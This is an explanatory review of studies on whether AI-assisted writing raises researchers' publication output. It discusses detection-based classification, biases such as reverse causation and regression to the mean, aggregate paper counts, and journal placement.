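The October 2025 version reported gains of 15% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, close to the 19% and 42% in the 2026 version, but it studied more prolific researchers. It covered 2021 to 2024 and matched 8,120 AI-assisted writers to 24,360 other researchers. Everyone in the sample had published at least one paper in each of 2021 and 2022, and the AI-assisted writers averaged 3.3 papers in 2022, five times as many as in the 2026 version. For them, a 36% gain is about 1.2 more papers a year, while the 42% gain in the 2026 version is about 0.27 more.

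The first version also added one to every paper count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This makes percentage gains look smaller, especially for people who publish little. If a researcher goes from one paper to two, their output doubles, but the adjusted count rises only 50%, from two to three. The 36% and 42% estimates are therefore on different scales, and the small increase between versions does not show that the effect was stronger than the team first thought.

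### Evidence from 2.1 million preprints

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Science*) collected about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, with some economics), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). Most of this evidence therefore concerns the natural sciences, and SSRN is the closest match to economics.

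The team built its own detector. For each archive, they took 2,000 abstracts a month from January to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They then recorded how often each word appeared in the original and rewritten sentences. A word might appear in one in 1,000 human sentences and 20 in 1,000 rewritten ones. A single sentence with that word is weak evidence of AI use, so the detector uses all the words in an abstract. It estimates how much of the abstract AI wrote by finding the mixture of human and AI sentences that would make those words most likely. The team counted an abstract as AI-assisted if the estimated AI share was above 10%.

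This method uses the whole vocabulary rather than a list of marker words. It examines only the abstract, so it can miss AI text elsewhere in the paper. On a sample of arXiv abstracts, its estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with those of GPTZero, which works quite differently.

The team dated each author's adoption of AI to the month of their first AI-assisted preprint and assumed that the author kept using it. The comparison group was authors with no such preprint by June 2024. The team assigned each of them a random adoption date so that it could compare the months before and after in both groups. It left out the adoption month itself because every adopter posted a paper that month by definition. As in the Basel study, the equation has a constant for each author and each period and assumes that adoption multiplies the expected number of papers, but it counts papers by month instead of by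 year.

The sample included only authors with at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021. The team also excluded arXiv papers on AI, a field that was growing quickly for other reasons. In the results table, the estimates of extra papers come from a separate calculation of the absolute increase, not the percentage increase.

| Archive | Authors | Gain in monthly output | Extra papers a year | Average papers in 2022 |
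|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 109,965 | 36% | 0.83 | 2.38 |
| bioRxiv | 43,218 | 53% | 0.66 | 1.65 |
| SSRN | 15,370 | 60% | 0.55 | 1.83 |

The two calculations agree on arXiv, where 0.83 is 35% of 2.38, but not on SSRN, where 0.55 extra papers is only 30% of the 2022 average, half the reported gain. The reported percentage is relative to what adopters would have posted without AI, which may have been less than they posted in 2022, since authors chosen for a productive 2018–2021 tend to slow down afterwards. Kusumegi and colleagues also caution that the additive method is poorly suited to counts of papers. For SSRN, the safest reading is that adopters posted roughly one extra paper every two years.

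Attribution to individual authors is a problem here too. In fields where papers most often have a single author, the gain was 25%, below all three main estimates. Restricting the adopters to first and last authors, who usually do most of the writing, left the results almost unchanged, as did splitting credit for each paper equally among its authors.

### Preprints and journal articles as evidence

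Preprints avoid the publication lag, so one from late 2023 could already reflect a year of ChatGPT use. The Basel estimates, however, include 2025, when agents could do much more than the chatbots behind the Cornell and Berkeley results.

A rise in journal articles is better evidence than a rise in preprints that the additional papers are of some use, because the preprints may include work that no journal would accept. But Scopus covers journals of very different standards, and average journal placement rose by only about 1% in 2024 and 2025.

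Preprint counts can also rise without any additional research if authors start posting papers they would once have sent straight to a journal, or if the archives themselves change. Kusumegi and colleagues noticed a surge of papers outside the social sciences on SSRN, probably because of its partnerships with journals such as *The Lancet*. They kept only the papers that authors had submitted directly, which reduced the SSRN collection from 676,000 papers to 394,000. Journal counts, on the other hand, miss good papers that are still under review.

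Despite these differences, both teams found large gains in output for researchers who write with AI. Both estimates may be too high, because a detector has more chances to find AI text in the work of an author who publishes more.

Neither team measured the work that goes into each paper. Fourie found that papers disclosing AI use ran about a tenth longer than the same economists' other papers, mostly because of longer appendices. Fourie also cites Jiang and Wang (2026), who found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between economists with and without research assistants.

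## How much of the measured gain is caused by AI?

AI probably causes some of the 72% gain in papers, but no study so far can show how much. Researchers who write with AI might have published more anyway. Both main studies also identify who writes with AI from the same papers they count as output, which can create a large apparent gain even if AI has no effect. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI-assisted writing is associated with higher output but that the share caused by AI is not yet known.

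### Were the AI users already on a rising path?

Before matching, researchers who later wrote with AI already published more than other researchers, and the gap was growing years before ChatGPT existed. It was 0.26 papers in 2019 and 0.41 in 2022. In a simple comparison after 2022, this existing trend would have looked like an effect of ChatGPT.

Filimonovic and colleagues deal with this by matching. In their matched sample, the gap between the groups in each year from 2019 to 2021 differs from the 2022 gap by less than 0.4%. But the team chose the pairs partly by their paper counts in those same years, so the gap was bound to be stable. This doesn't show whether the groups would have kept moving in parallel after 2022.

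Matching on past output can also create an apparent gain through regression to the mean. Future AI-assisted writers averaged 1.21 papers in 2022, but the matched ones averaged only 0.64, so matching selected members of that group with low counts. The other researchers averaged 0.80, much closer to 0.64. Some low counts reflect temporary bad luck, such as a slow referee. If, as an illustration, every matched researcher later recovered a quarter of the distance to their own group's average, the AI-assisted writers would rise to 0.78 papers and the comparison group to 0.68, an apparent gain of 15% without any help from AI. The team matched on four years of records, which reduces the influence of luck compared with matching on one. When the team matched on propensity scores alone, which ties the pairs less closely to past output, the estimate fell from 72% to 62%.

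Prolific authors seem to use AI more. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates the amount of AI-modified text in 1.1 million papers, mostly from the natural sciences and computer science, and finds more of it in papers whose first authors post preprints more often. The method estimates AI text for a whole group of papers and does not label individual authors, so having more papers to check does not by itself raise the estimate for prolific authors. The pattern could arise because productive people take up AI sooner or because AI makes people more productive.

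Matching cannot remove differences that arise after 2022. Filimonovic and colleagues name research funding, institutional support and motivation as examples.

### Coauthors and hidden users

Some researchers classified as AI users may not have used it themselves, because a coauthor did. When the Basel team classified researchers by their solo papers alone, the gain in 2025 was 52%. That check covers about 3,000 researchers, against 107,418 in the main analysis. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 34% to 72%, so the effect could be as large as the main estimate or half that size. The check also includes only researchers who published a solo paper after ChatGPT's release, which AI may have made easier.

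Kusumegi and colleagues checked their result in biology by counting only the authors who wrote the text as adopters. They used a language model to identify these authors from the contribution statements in about 53,000 bioRxiv papers. The gain was similar to the one in their main analysis. They could not repeat the check for the social sciences because few papers on SSRN or arXiv include such statements.

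The comparison group may instead make the measured gap too small, because some of its members may benefit from AI through colleagues or use it themselves without leaving marker words. Dropping comparison authors with such colleagues raised the estimate to 81% or 88%. If a quarter of the comparison authors used AI and gained as much as the visible users, the true effect would have to be 126% to produce a gap of 72%. If more than 58% of them gained that much, even a very large effect could not produce a 72% gap, because the comparison group would share in too much of it. In Anthropic's survey of early 2026, 81% of social scientists had used AI in their research at least once. So either hidden users gain much less than visible ones, perhaps because many use AI only lightly, or a good part of the gap has another cause.

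### Publication lags and missing researchers

Many papers published in 2023 were finished before ChatGPT appeared, so a marker word in one of them is weak evidence of AI use. The Basel team therefore reclassified researchers, giving more weight to later papers. In the version with the strongest weighting, a 2023 paper counts once, a 2024 paper three times and a 2025 paper nine times. With these weights, the measured gain in 2025 was 75%.

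This changes who counts as an AI-assisted writer, but it does not explain the gain in 2023. The coefficients for each field, converted to percentages, make that gain look odd:

| Field | Gain in 2023 | Gain in 2024 | Gain in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 31% | 40% | 69% |
| Psychology | 22% | 43% | 70% |
| Other social sciences | 15% | 41% | 72% |

Economics journals are slow, so the field should have been among the last to show an effect of ChatGPT, yet its gain in 2023 was the largest of the three. It's hard to believe that ChatGPT raised economists' published output by 31% within thirteen months, even though Scopus also covers much faster journals and a chatbot could have sped up final revisions. If something else produced much of the 2023 gain, it may have inflated the gains in later years as well.

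The sample also excludes researchers who did not publish both before and after ChatGPT's release, because the team compares each researcher's vocabulary across the two periods. A non-user who stopped publishing after 2022 therefore drops out instead of counting as a zero, which makes the comparison group look more productive than it was. Someone whom AI helped to publish one paper instead of none enters the AI-assisted group with a low count. Both effects would make the estimate too low. Everyone in the matched sample had also published their first paper by 2019, so the results do not cover doctoral students who began publishing after ChatGPT appeared.

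### More papers, more chances to be flagged

The most serious problem is reverse causation, because publishing more makes a researcher more likely to be classified as an AI user, whether or not AI helps them. A researcher who used none of the twelve marker words before 2023 is counted as an AI-assisted writer as soon as one appears in a later title or abstract, and each further paper is another chance for that to happen.

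An invented case shows how this works. Half of a group of researchers publish one paper after 2022 and the other half publish five. Every abstract has a 20% chance of containing a marker word, and AI has no effect on anyone's output. A researcher with one paper has a 20% chance of being flagged. A researcher with five papers avoids a flag only if all five abstracts are free of marker words, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. The other 67% are flagged. The flagged group therefore consists mainly of people with five papers:

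- Flagged researchers average (0.20 × 1 + 0.67 × 5) / (0.20 + 0.67) = 4.1 papers.
- The others average (0.80 × 1 + 0.33 × 5) / (0.80 + 0.33) = 2.2 papers.

The flagged researchers seem to publish 89% more. This is an illustration and not an estimate of the bias in the Basel study, because the size of the false gain depends on the numbers chosen. It's smaller when researchers differ less in output or when marker words are rarer:

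| Papers after 2022 (half of researchers each) | 10% chance of a marker word | 20% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| One or three | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| One or five | 63% | 89% | 122% |

Matching on output before 2023 does not help here, because the researchers in the example could all have had identical records until then. The constant for each researcher in the Basel equation does not help either, because it accounts only for lasting differences.

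The false gain would also grow over time. Marker words were rare in 2023 and much more common in 2025, so an extra paper in 2025 adds more to the chance of a flag than one in 2023. Even if AI had no effect, the gap between flagged and unflagged researchers would then widen each year, as it does in the Basel results.

Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that this link may bias their estimate upwards, but say the gain stays large under all their other definitions of an AI-assisted writer. However, those definitions use all of a researcher's later papers, or all the later solo-authored ones, so each extra paper still raises the chance that the researcher is flagged.

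One of the checks suggests that the problem is real. When the team dropped the 5% of AI-assisted writers whose use of marker words rose least, the gain fell from 72% to 66%. Dropping the bottom 10% lowered it to 59%. One stray "delve" makes up a smaller share of five abstracts than of one, so the researchers with the smallest rises probably include many prolific people who used a single marker word. Dropping them should lower a false gain, but it could also lower a true one if people who publish a lot with AI edit its text more carefully.

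The vocabulary check offers some reassurance about who is in the AI group. One stray word could not have made abstracts 10% more varied, so the group must contain many people whose writing really changed. When the team counted people as AI users only if they used both more marker words and a more varied vocabulary, the gain was 12% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 68% in 2025. The lower figure for 2023 fits better with publication lags. But among real AI users, the prolific ones are still the most likely to be flagged.

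A simple remedy would be to classify each researcher from one later abstract, chosen at random. In the invented case, this would flag 20% of each half, both groups would average three papers, and the false gain would disappear. However, many real users would end up in the comparison group. The team doesn't report a check that uses this approach.

### The dispute over the preprint study

The study of 2.1 million preprints has a related problem, and economists have argued about it in public. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, object to how the study dates adoption, by the month of an author's first flagged preprint. If a detector flags each paper with probability p, an author who posts n papers in a month is flagged in that month with probability

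q(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which rises with n. The adoption month therefore tends to be a busy one. Kusumegi and colleagues left that month out of their main estimate, but Renault and colleagues point out that the months before it are also unusual. They contain no flagged paper, by definition, and months without a flagged paper tend to be months with few papers.

Suppose an author posts an average of 0.2 papers a month, at random times, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of papers. In the month before the first flag, only unflagged papers count, so the expected number is 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16. After the first flag, papers count whether or not they are flagged, so the average returns to 0.2. Output appears to have risen by 25%. If the detector wrongly flags a share p of papers, the false gain is 1/(1 − p) − 1, however productive the author is.

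The comparison group adds to the problem. It includes only people with no flagged preprint up to June 2024, and those who posted little in 2023 and 2024 were more likely to meet that condition.

Renault and colleagues first tested their argument on simulated data for 100,000 authors whose output did not respond to AI. Over 1,000 runs, the method found a statistically significant gain 99.8% of the time when they dated adoption from the first flag, and 4.9% of the time when they chose the date at random, which is about what chance would produce. They then repeated the original analysis on real arXiv data, replacing the AI detector with rules that have nothing to do with AI. The table shows the average result for the months after "adoption", relative to the month before.

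| What counts as adopting AI | Coefficient | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| First paper flagged by a rebuilt version of the AI detector | 0.36 | 43% |
| First abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" (average of three runs) | 0.37 | 45% |
| First paper flagged at random (average of three runs) | 0.30 | 35% |
| First paper flagged by the AI detector between January 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT | 0.11 | 12% |

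The first row is not directly comparable with the published 36%, which compares the months after adoption with all the earlier ones.

*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), a response that appeared two months later, argues that a placebo test of this kind cannot show that the true effect is zero. If AI did cause an author's output to surge, even a random flag would tend to land in the surge, because more of the author's papers fall there. The random flags would identify roughly the right authors and months and so pick up part of the real effect. On this argument, the placebo results overstate how much of the gain is false.

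The argument is sound for the random flags and the everyday words, since Renault and colleagues applied both to papers from 2023 and 2024, when AI could have had an effect. It does not apply to the simulation, which contains no AI effect, or explain the 12% gain in the earlier period, when nobody could have used ChatGPT to write a preprint. That 12% is the cleanest measure of the false gain, but it probably understates its full size, because the detector flagged fewer papers in those years and fewer flags mean a smaller false gain. Renault and colleagues say that a gain of this shape is not distinctive evidence of an AI effect, but they do not claim that AI has no effect.

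The two sides also disagree about why the original study's estimate fell when Kusumegi and colleagues required more AI text before flagging a paper. Raising the cutoff from 10% to 50% of the abstract cut the estimated gain from 36% to 20% on arXiv and from 60% to 43% on SSRN. Kusumegi and colleagues say that a high cutoff puts light users in the comparison group, which shrinks the gap. Renault and colleagues reply that a high cutoff flags fewer papers and so produces a smaller false gain. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so this check cannot show which is right.

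Another check has a similar weakness. Kusumegi and colleagues removed authors with borderline papers, to be surer of who had adopted AI and when. In the strictest version, the gain on SSRN rose from 60% to 72%. But the check required adopters to have a history free of both borderline and flagged papers, and comparison authors to have neither for the whole period. Both rules favour people who posted few papers in the months the method uses as its baseline, so the false gain should rise too.

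Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledged in the original article that the date of adoption might depend on output. In many checks, they varied the detector, the cutoff, the fields and which authors received credit, but they always dated adoption from the first flagged paper.

### Is a gain of 72% plausible?

If researchers work the same hours and AI's only effect is to save time, they must spend 42% less time on each paper to produce 72% more papers, since 1/1.72 is 0.58. The lower estimate, a 52% gain, requires 34% less time per paper.

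That is a lot for the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which researchers would have used for most papers that appeared in 2025. If AI made tasks three times faster, it would have had to speed up 63% of the work on a paper. In the earlier example of an economist who spends 400 of 1,000 hours on writing and coding, making those tasks three times faster saved 27% of the total time, before subtracting the time needed to check AI output.

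But researchers could publish 72% more without saving 42% of the time on every paper. Many have unfinished projects on which only the writing remains. A chatbot can save most of the hours left on such a project, so output could jump for a few years until the backlog runs out. Scholars can also join more projects while doing less on each, and both studies count a paper in full for every author. The Basel estimate holds the number of coauthors constant (without this control, the gain is 79%), but it can't hold constant how much work each of them does.

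Time savings alone are unlikely to explain the full 72%. A backlog or lighter contributions could explain some of the rest, but neither would imply that researchers can keep publishing at that rate.

### Designs that could give a better answer

A stronger study would identify AI users from something other than the papers it counts. The table compares the two existing designs with four alternatives.

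| Design | Who counts as exposed to AI | What it solves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker words and matching (Basel) | Authors whose later papers contain more marker words | Differences in output before 2023 | Prolific authors are more likely to be flagged |
| First flagged preprint (Cornell and Berkeley) | Authors from the month of their first flagged preprint | Lasting differences between authors | The adoption date depends on output |
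| Groups fixed in advance | Groups expected to gain more from AI, such as researchers far from English | Classification no longer depends on later papers | The groups may diverge for other reasons |
| Observed use | People whose account records show AI use | Hidden use and wrong dates | People still choose whether to use AI |
| Staggered access | Departments or universities, from the date they receive access | Authors no longer choose their own starting date | Many already have private accounts |
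| Random access | Winners of a lottery for AI tools | Users no longer differ from non-users at the start | Losers can buy access themselves |

Randomly assigning access to AI would give the clearest answer. A lottery would give half of a group of volunteer researchers a paid AI agent and some training. The study would then compare everyone who won with everyone who lost, including winners who never used the tool, because leaving them out would bring back self-selection.

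Such a trial would have to be fairly large, because publication counts vary widely between people. The economists in the matched Basel sample averaged 0.68 papers in 2022, with a standard deviation of 0.86. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% gain in one year's papers. If half of the control group bought the same tool, the difference between the groups would halve and the trial would need about 1,600 people in each.

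Staggered-access studies compare researchers who get access to AI at different times because of someone else's decision. For example, a university might, for budget reasons, buy licences for its economics department one year and for sociology the next, and a study could compare the two departments during the year when only economics had them. This works only if the licences change how researchers use AI. Filimonovic and colleagues note that national restrictions on ChatGPT have done little to stop scientists from using it, and university licences may make just as little difference where most researchers already pay for their own accounts.

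Records of actual use would show who uses AI, for which tasks and since when, including coding and analysis that abstracts don't reveal. On their own, they would not show cause and effect, because ambitious researchers may use AI more. Combined with a lottery, they would show how much the lottery increased winners' AI use relative to losers'.

Economics journals publish slowly, so a trial using any of these designs would have to report its first results in working papers if it started now.

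## Has the total number of papers risen as much as individual output?

The total number of papers has risen less than individual output. Economists have posted new working papers at a faster rate since 2024, but on most archives growth rose by only about five percentage points a year, and submissions to leading journals have risen less. If AI-assisted writers published 72% more, the total should have grown more than it has. Part of the difference comes from how the studies count papers, and part probably comes from the 72% estimate being too high.

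### Working papers

Economists were posting more papers every year long before ChatGPT, so a rising total is not evidence of an AI effect. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, therefore tested whether growth had sped up by comparing annual growth in 2022–24 with annual growth from 2024 to mid-2026. The last column of the table gives the percentage by which the 2026 count exceeds what it would have been if the earlier growth rate had continued. For arXiv economics, where annual growth rose from 14% to 19%, the excess is 9% (1.19² / 1.14² ≈ 1.09).

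| Archive | Annual growth, 2022–24 | Annual growth, 2024–26 | Papers above the earlier path |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, economics | 14% | 19% | 9% |
| arXiv, statistics | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| arXiv, machine learning | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| NBER | 5% | 9% | 8% |

Growth did not change in machine learning, where Goldsmith-Pinkham had expected the biggest jump. Only NBER affiliates can post in its series, so the NBER row covers established, research-active economists.

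In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) also found little acceleration across arXiv as a whole. The exception was the artificial intelligence category, which has more than quadrupled in recent years. Brand suspects that language models have so far affected science mainly by increasing the number of papers about language models.

Counting arXiv papers by the wrong date can easily produce a much more dramatic result. The archive records when authors first posted a paper and when they last updated it, and a count based on the second date assigns every revised paper to the date of its latest revision. Suppose economists post 1,000 papers every year and revise 300 of them the year after. At the end of 2025, the count for 2024 would be 1,000, with 700 papers posted that year and not revised since, and 300 papers from 2023 that were revised in 2024. The count for 2025 would be 1,300,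 because it would include 300 revised papers from 2024 and all 1,000 new ones, which nobody has revised yet. Posting would seem to have jumped by 30% when it had not changed. The false jump always falls in the latest period, which is also where one would look for an effect of AI agents.

SSRN matters more to economists than arXiv, but its papers are much harder to count. Goldsmith-Pinkham found a handful of old copies of its web pages in the Wayback Machine, an internet archive, and took from them the total number of papers in its economics and finance sections. That total grew by about 5% a year from 2020 through 2025 and recently by about 10%. He calls this his softest evidence.

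The SSRN rates can't be compared with those in the table because they measure growth in the archive's total holdings, not in the number of new papers each year. If an archive holds 100,000 papers, growth of 5% means 5,000 new papers in a year and growth of 10% means 10,000. The SSRN figures therefore imply that authors are posting about twice as many new papers a year as before, a far larger rise than on arXiv or at NBER. However, with so few snapshots, a one-off event such as a bulk upload of older papers could produce the same figures.

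A few people can also raise the SSRN total noticeably. The economist Nicholas Polson had posted 258 papers there in 2026 by 26 August, 104 of them that month, according to a count in Economist Writing Every Day's *Nicholas Polson Has Written Over 200 Academic Papers in 2026 (so far)* (2026). Daron Acemoglu, a prolific Nobel laureate, had 15 new papers or publications in the same period. Most of Polson's papers are of normal length, and he wrote a little over 100 of them with the engineering professor Vadim Sokolov. The blog takes it as obvious that AI helped. Kusumegi and colleagues kept about 5,000 SSRN papers a month for their study, so 104 papers would be about 2% of a typical month.

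By late September 2026, Goldsmith-Pinkham was reporting that the number of working papers had grown substantially, though unevenly across outlets. A friend had written to him about a batch of 44 new NBER papers. By comparison, Wallsten counted 11,718 papers in the series from 2018 through October 2026, an average of about 25 a week. One large batch is weak evidence of growth, but it is consistent with Goldsmith-Pinkham's other numbers.

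### Submissions to journals and conferences

Submissions are a useful check because they aren't capped by a journal's limited space. The *American Economic Review* received fewer submissions in 2025 than at its peak in 2018. Among the other American Economic Association journals that Goldsmith-Pinkham counted, submissions grew quickly at two applied ones, *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* and *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*. Submissions across the group fell after 2018, possibly because the association raised its fees, so some of the recent rise is a recovery.

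Theory journals show a similar fall. The editor's report of *Theoretical Economics* gives 280 submissions in each of three recent years, against 327 in 2018/19, and mentions new fees and a competing journal as possible reasons. At *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, submissions fell from 415 in 2018 to 341 in 2023. Neither journal shows a surge in the first year of ChatGPT. Submissions rose at *American Economic Review: Insights*, which publishes short papers. The American Economic Association's 2024 report on the journal gives just over 700, more than in either of the previous two years.

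Outside economics, submission growth varies by journal. The *American Political Science Review* received a record 1,711 submissions in 2024, only 4% more than in 2023, and its editors note that submissions usually rise when a new team takes over, as one did that year. Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* have risen 42% since late 2022, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*. Some of that growth may have happened without AI, but in *More Versus Better* (2026), the journal's task force attributes the strain on its operations to language models combined with pressure to publish.

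Changes in the number of papers show up sooner in conference submissions than in journals. NBER's Summer Institute, the main annual gathering of American economists for unpublished work, received 3,448 submissions in 2025 (NBER, *Summer Institute 2025*, 2025) and 3,986 in 2026 (NBER, *Summer Institute 2026*, 2026), a rise of 16%. The organisers chose about 600 papers each year, so the acceptance rate fell from 17.4% to 14.8%.

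This is a sharper rise than Goldsmith-Pinkham found in September, when he gathered data from economics and finance conferences and from journal editors. He judged the growth in submissions less dramatic than the growth in working papers, and much less dramatic than the growth in AI research submissions. ICLR, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 20,000 papers in 2026, with growth reaching 60% a year. He attributes the gap with AI to researchers there gaining new tools and a huge set of new questions at the same time, while economists gained only the tools. Economists also have to present and defend their work, which may discourage them from submitting papers they barely understand.

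Output in economics has not grown on the scale of book publishing, where writing is most of the work and authors can publish without an editor. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that the number of new books released each month tripled between 2022 and late 2025. More than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text.

### Are good ideas the constraint?

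In a thread on X in March, the labour economist Arin Dube (2026) made the bottleneck argument, with ideas as the slow step. He wrote that language models replace good research assistants, not good ideas, so they had not raised the number of NBER papers or of submissions to top journals above trend. In his view, a shortage of assistants had never been what held economists back. Claude Code had made particular tasks faster, he wrote, but those tasks are only parts of a longer process.

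Several people replied that papers on SSRN and arXiv had increased, so the effect might appear first on sites that don't select papers. Megan Stevenson objected that it was too early to judge, because capable agents had existed for only three months. Claude Code was already a year old, so she presumably meant agents good enough to do research work. Dube accepted that the tools were new but distrusted the argument, because people can always say that a new world began three months ago.

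Later counts support Stevenson on timing. Growth at NBER had risen from 5% to 9% by mid-year, and Goldsmith-Pinkham's September figures suggest a further increase. Dube's observation about top journals has held up better, at least for the *American Economic Review*.

If AI does the work of research assistants, as the first half of his explanation holds, economists should be thanking fewer of them. Wallsten had language models read the acknowledgments of every NBER paper in the sample. The share that thanked a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% afterwards. Some of that fall may be a return to normal, since the share was highest in 2021 and 2022. Compared with 2018 and 2019 alone, it fell by two to two and a half percentage points. Papers that still thank assistants name as many as before.

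The large change is in NBER's small series on statistical methods. Between 29% and 52% of its papers credited a research assistant in each year from 2018 to 2025, but only 2 of 28 did in 2026. Eight of the 28 disclosed using AI, mostly for tasks such as drafting and coding. Wallsten found this by looking through every programme, which makes a chance result more likely, and authors don't always thank the assistants they hire. Still, the newest tools would barely show in these papers yet, because authors finish the research well before the paper appears.

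This weakens Dube's inference. If economists had handed their assistants' work to AI and totals had still stayed flat, ideas would be a likely limit on output. But if most still employed assistants as before, totals may have stayed flat because economists had not yet changed how they work. Brand suggests another limit, the attention a researcher needs to understand what the model produced. He also checked whether researchers were putting more into each paper instead of writing more papers, and found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems.

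### Do the two sets of figures conflict?

Suppose 40% of researchers write with AI, their output rises 72% in three years, and everyone else stays on their old trend. If both groups started with the same output, the total rises by 0.4 × 72%, or 29%, which is about 9% a year on top of the trend. The 40% is an assumption, so the table also gives results for other shares and for smaller gains.

| Share of researchers who write with AI | Their output rises 20% | Rises 52% | Rises 72% |
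|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% a year | 3.4% a year | 4.6% a year |
| 40% | 2.6% a year | 6.5% a year | 8.8% a year |
| 60% | 3.9% a year | 9.5% a year | 12.7% a year |

The conflict is worse because, in the Basel data, AI-assisted writers already published about 50% more than the others before ChatGPT. These writers, 40% of the researchers, would therefore account for half of the output, and a 72% gain for them would raise the total by 36%, or almost 11% a year.

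Growth on arXiv and at NBER sped up by four or five points, about half of that. The comparison is not quite fair, because ChatGPT was available for nearly all of Goldsmith-Pinkham's earlier period too, so a steady effect of AI would raise growth in both periods and barely change it between them. Combining the 40% with the Basel gains of 19%, 42% and 72% gives about 8 extra points of growth a year in 2022–24 and 10 in 2025, an acceleration of only two points. But growth should then already have been high in the first period, and total growth at NBER was 5%, less than the 8 points AI alone should have added. The Basel estimate could still apply to NBER's economists, but only under the strong assumption that their output would otherwise have fallen by about 3% a year, perhaps after a busy pandemic.

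Coauthorship accounts for part of the gap. If three economists who each write one paper a year start putting all three names on every paper, each has three papers a year by the counting method both main studies use, but the total is still three. Brand followed researchers who had posted on arXiv before 2020 and found a sharp rise in papers per author when he used that method. When he divided the credit for each paper among its authors, papers per author were lower and almost flat. Most arXiv papers are in physics, mathematics and computer science, so the pattern may be weaker in economics.

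Kusumegi and colleagues, however, found nearly the same gain for AI users when they divided credit for each paper among its coauthors. Both results can be right if other established authors were producing less, if AI users were too few to move the average, or if part of their measured gain was not real. The 17% rise in coauthors that Filimonovic and colleagues found does not settle whether papers had more authors, because it counts the different people a researcher worked with in a year. Someone who publishes 72% more papers could easily work with 17% more people without any paper having more authors.

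AI users may also be taking places from other researchers. A journal with room for 100 papers might publish 50 by AI users and 50 by everyone else. If AI users then win 63 of the places, the others are left with 37. AI users' output has risen by 26% and the others' has fallen by 26%, so a difference-in-differences estimate gives a gain of about 70% (1.26 / 0.74), although the journal publishes as many papers as before. Filimonovic and colleagues warn that their estimates do not measure effects on science as a whole, partly because journals will adjust their standards as more authors write with AI. Displacement can explain only part of the gap, because the Scopus journals together can publish more papers, and it cannot explain gains in preprints, because an archive has no fixed number of places.

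That leaves the possibility that the estimates are too high, for the reasons that Renault and colleagues and others have given. As a rough check, the number of economics working papers on arXiv was 9% above its earlier trend by 2026. If 40% of authors wrote all the extra papers, they were each producing about 22% more than the trend implied. The true gain since 2022 would be larger if AI was already raising output before 2024, but it would have to be more than three times as large to reach 72%.

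## Are the published papers better or worse?

AI-assisted writers publish in journals of about the same standing as before. In the Basel study, average journal placement rose by only about 1% in 2024 and 2025, while output rose by 42% and 72%. The spread in placement widened, partly by chance, as each author's best-placed paper of the year moved up the journal ranking and the worst-placed one moved down. Citations show no clear change in quality either, though nearly all the citation evidence comes from outside the social sciences.

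### Where the extra papers appeared

Filimonovic and colleagues measured placement as the average SJR of the journals in which a researcher published each year. Relative to the comparison group, AI-assisted writers' average SJR rose by 0.25% in 2023, which is too little to distinguish from zero, and by about 1% in each of the next two years. Matched researchers averaged an SJR of about 3.9 in 2022, so a 1% rise is about 0.04 points. Among economists alone, the 2025 gain was 2.4%, but that estimate is only weakly significant.

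The 1% gain also depends on how Filimonovic and colleagues identified AI-assisted writers. It disappeared when they used only solo-authored papers to identify them. Giving later papers more weight cut it to between 0.5% and 0.8% in 2025, mostly indistinguishable from zero. The gain rose to 2.2% when they required a more varied vocabulary as well as more marker words, and to 2.6% when they added marker words that had only doubled in frequency. They call the gain their least robust finding.

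A researcher who published nothing in 2025 has no placement for that year, so the team carries forward the value from the researcher's last year with a publication. This keeps everyone in the sample, but many of the 2025 values are from earlier years, which probably makes any change look smaller.

The team also counted papers in the top 5% of journals in each field, ranked by 2019 SJR. This group is much wider than the top five in economics, since in a field with 600 journals it would contain 30. In 2023 and 2024, AI-assisted writers' output grew equally fast inside and outside this group. In 2025 it was up 81% inside and 71% outside. That difference barely changes the share of papers in top-5% journals. If 10 of every 100 papers had been in these journals before, 18 of every 172 would be afterwards, a rise from 10% to 10.5%.

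### The best and worst paper of the year

An average can hide movement in both directions, so the team also looked at the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked journals each researcher published in each year. The table shows the changes for AI-assisted writers relative to the comparison group. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Journal placement | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025, with the number of papers held fixed |
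|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the year | +2.2% | +4.0% | +5.0% | +2.8% |
| Average | +0.25%* | +1% | +1% | +1% |
| Worst of the year | −1.8% | −2.3% | −3.3% | −0.7%* |

Part of this widening occurs simply because authors publish more papers. Suppose a paper's placement were as random as the roll of a die. An author with one paper a year would average 3.5, and that paper would be both the best and the worst. With two papers, the higher roll averages 4.47 and the lower one 2.53. With three, the figures are 4.96 and 2.04. The average roll is still 3.5 because the papers are no better or worse than before. A small increase in output can produce gaps like those in the table. If 18 of every 100 authors went from one paper to two and nobody else changed, the average best placement would rise by 5% and the average worst would fall by 5%.

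To separate this effect from real improvement, Filimonovic and colleagues controlled for the number of papers, which in effect compares authors who published equally often that year. The best placement was still 2.8% higher in 2025, but the drop in the worst placement was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the worst placement fell mainly because authors published more, and that the rise in the best placement did not come from volume alone.

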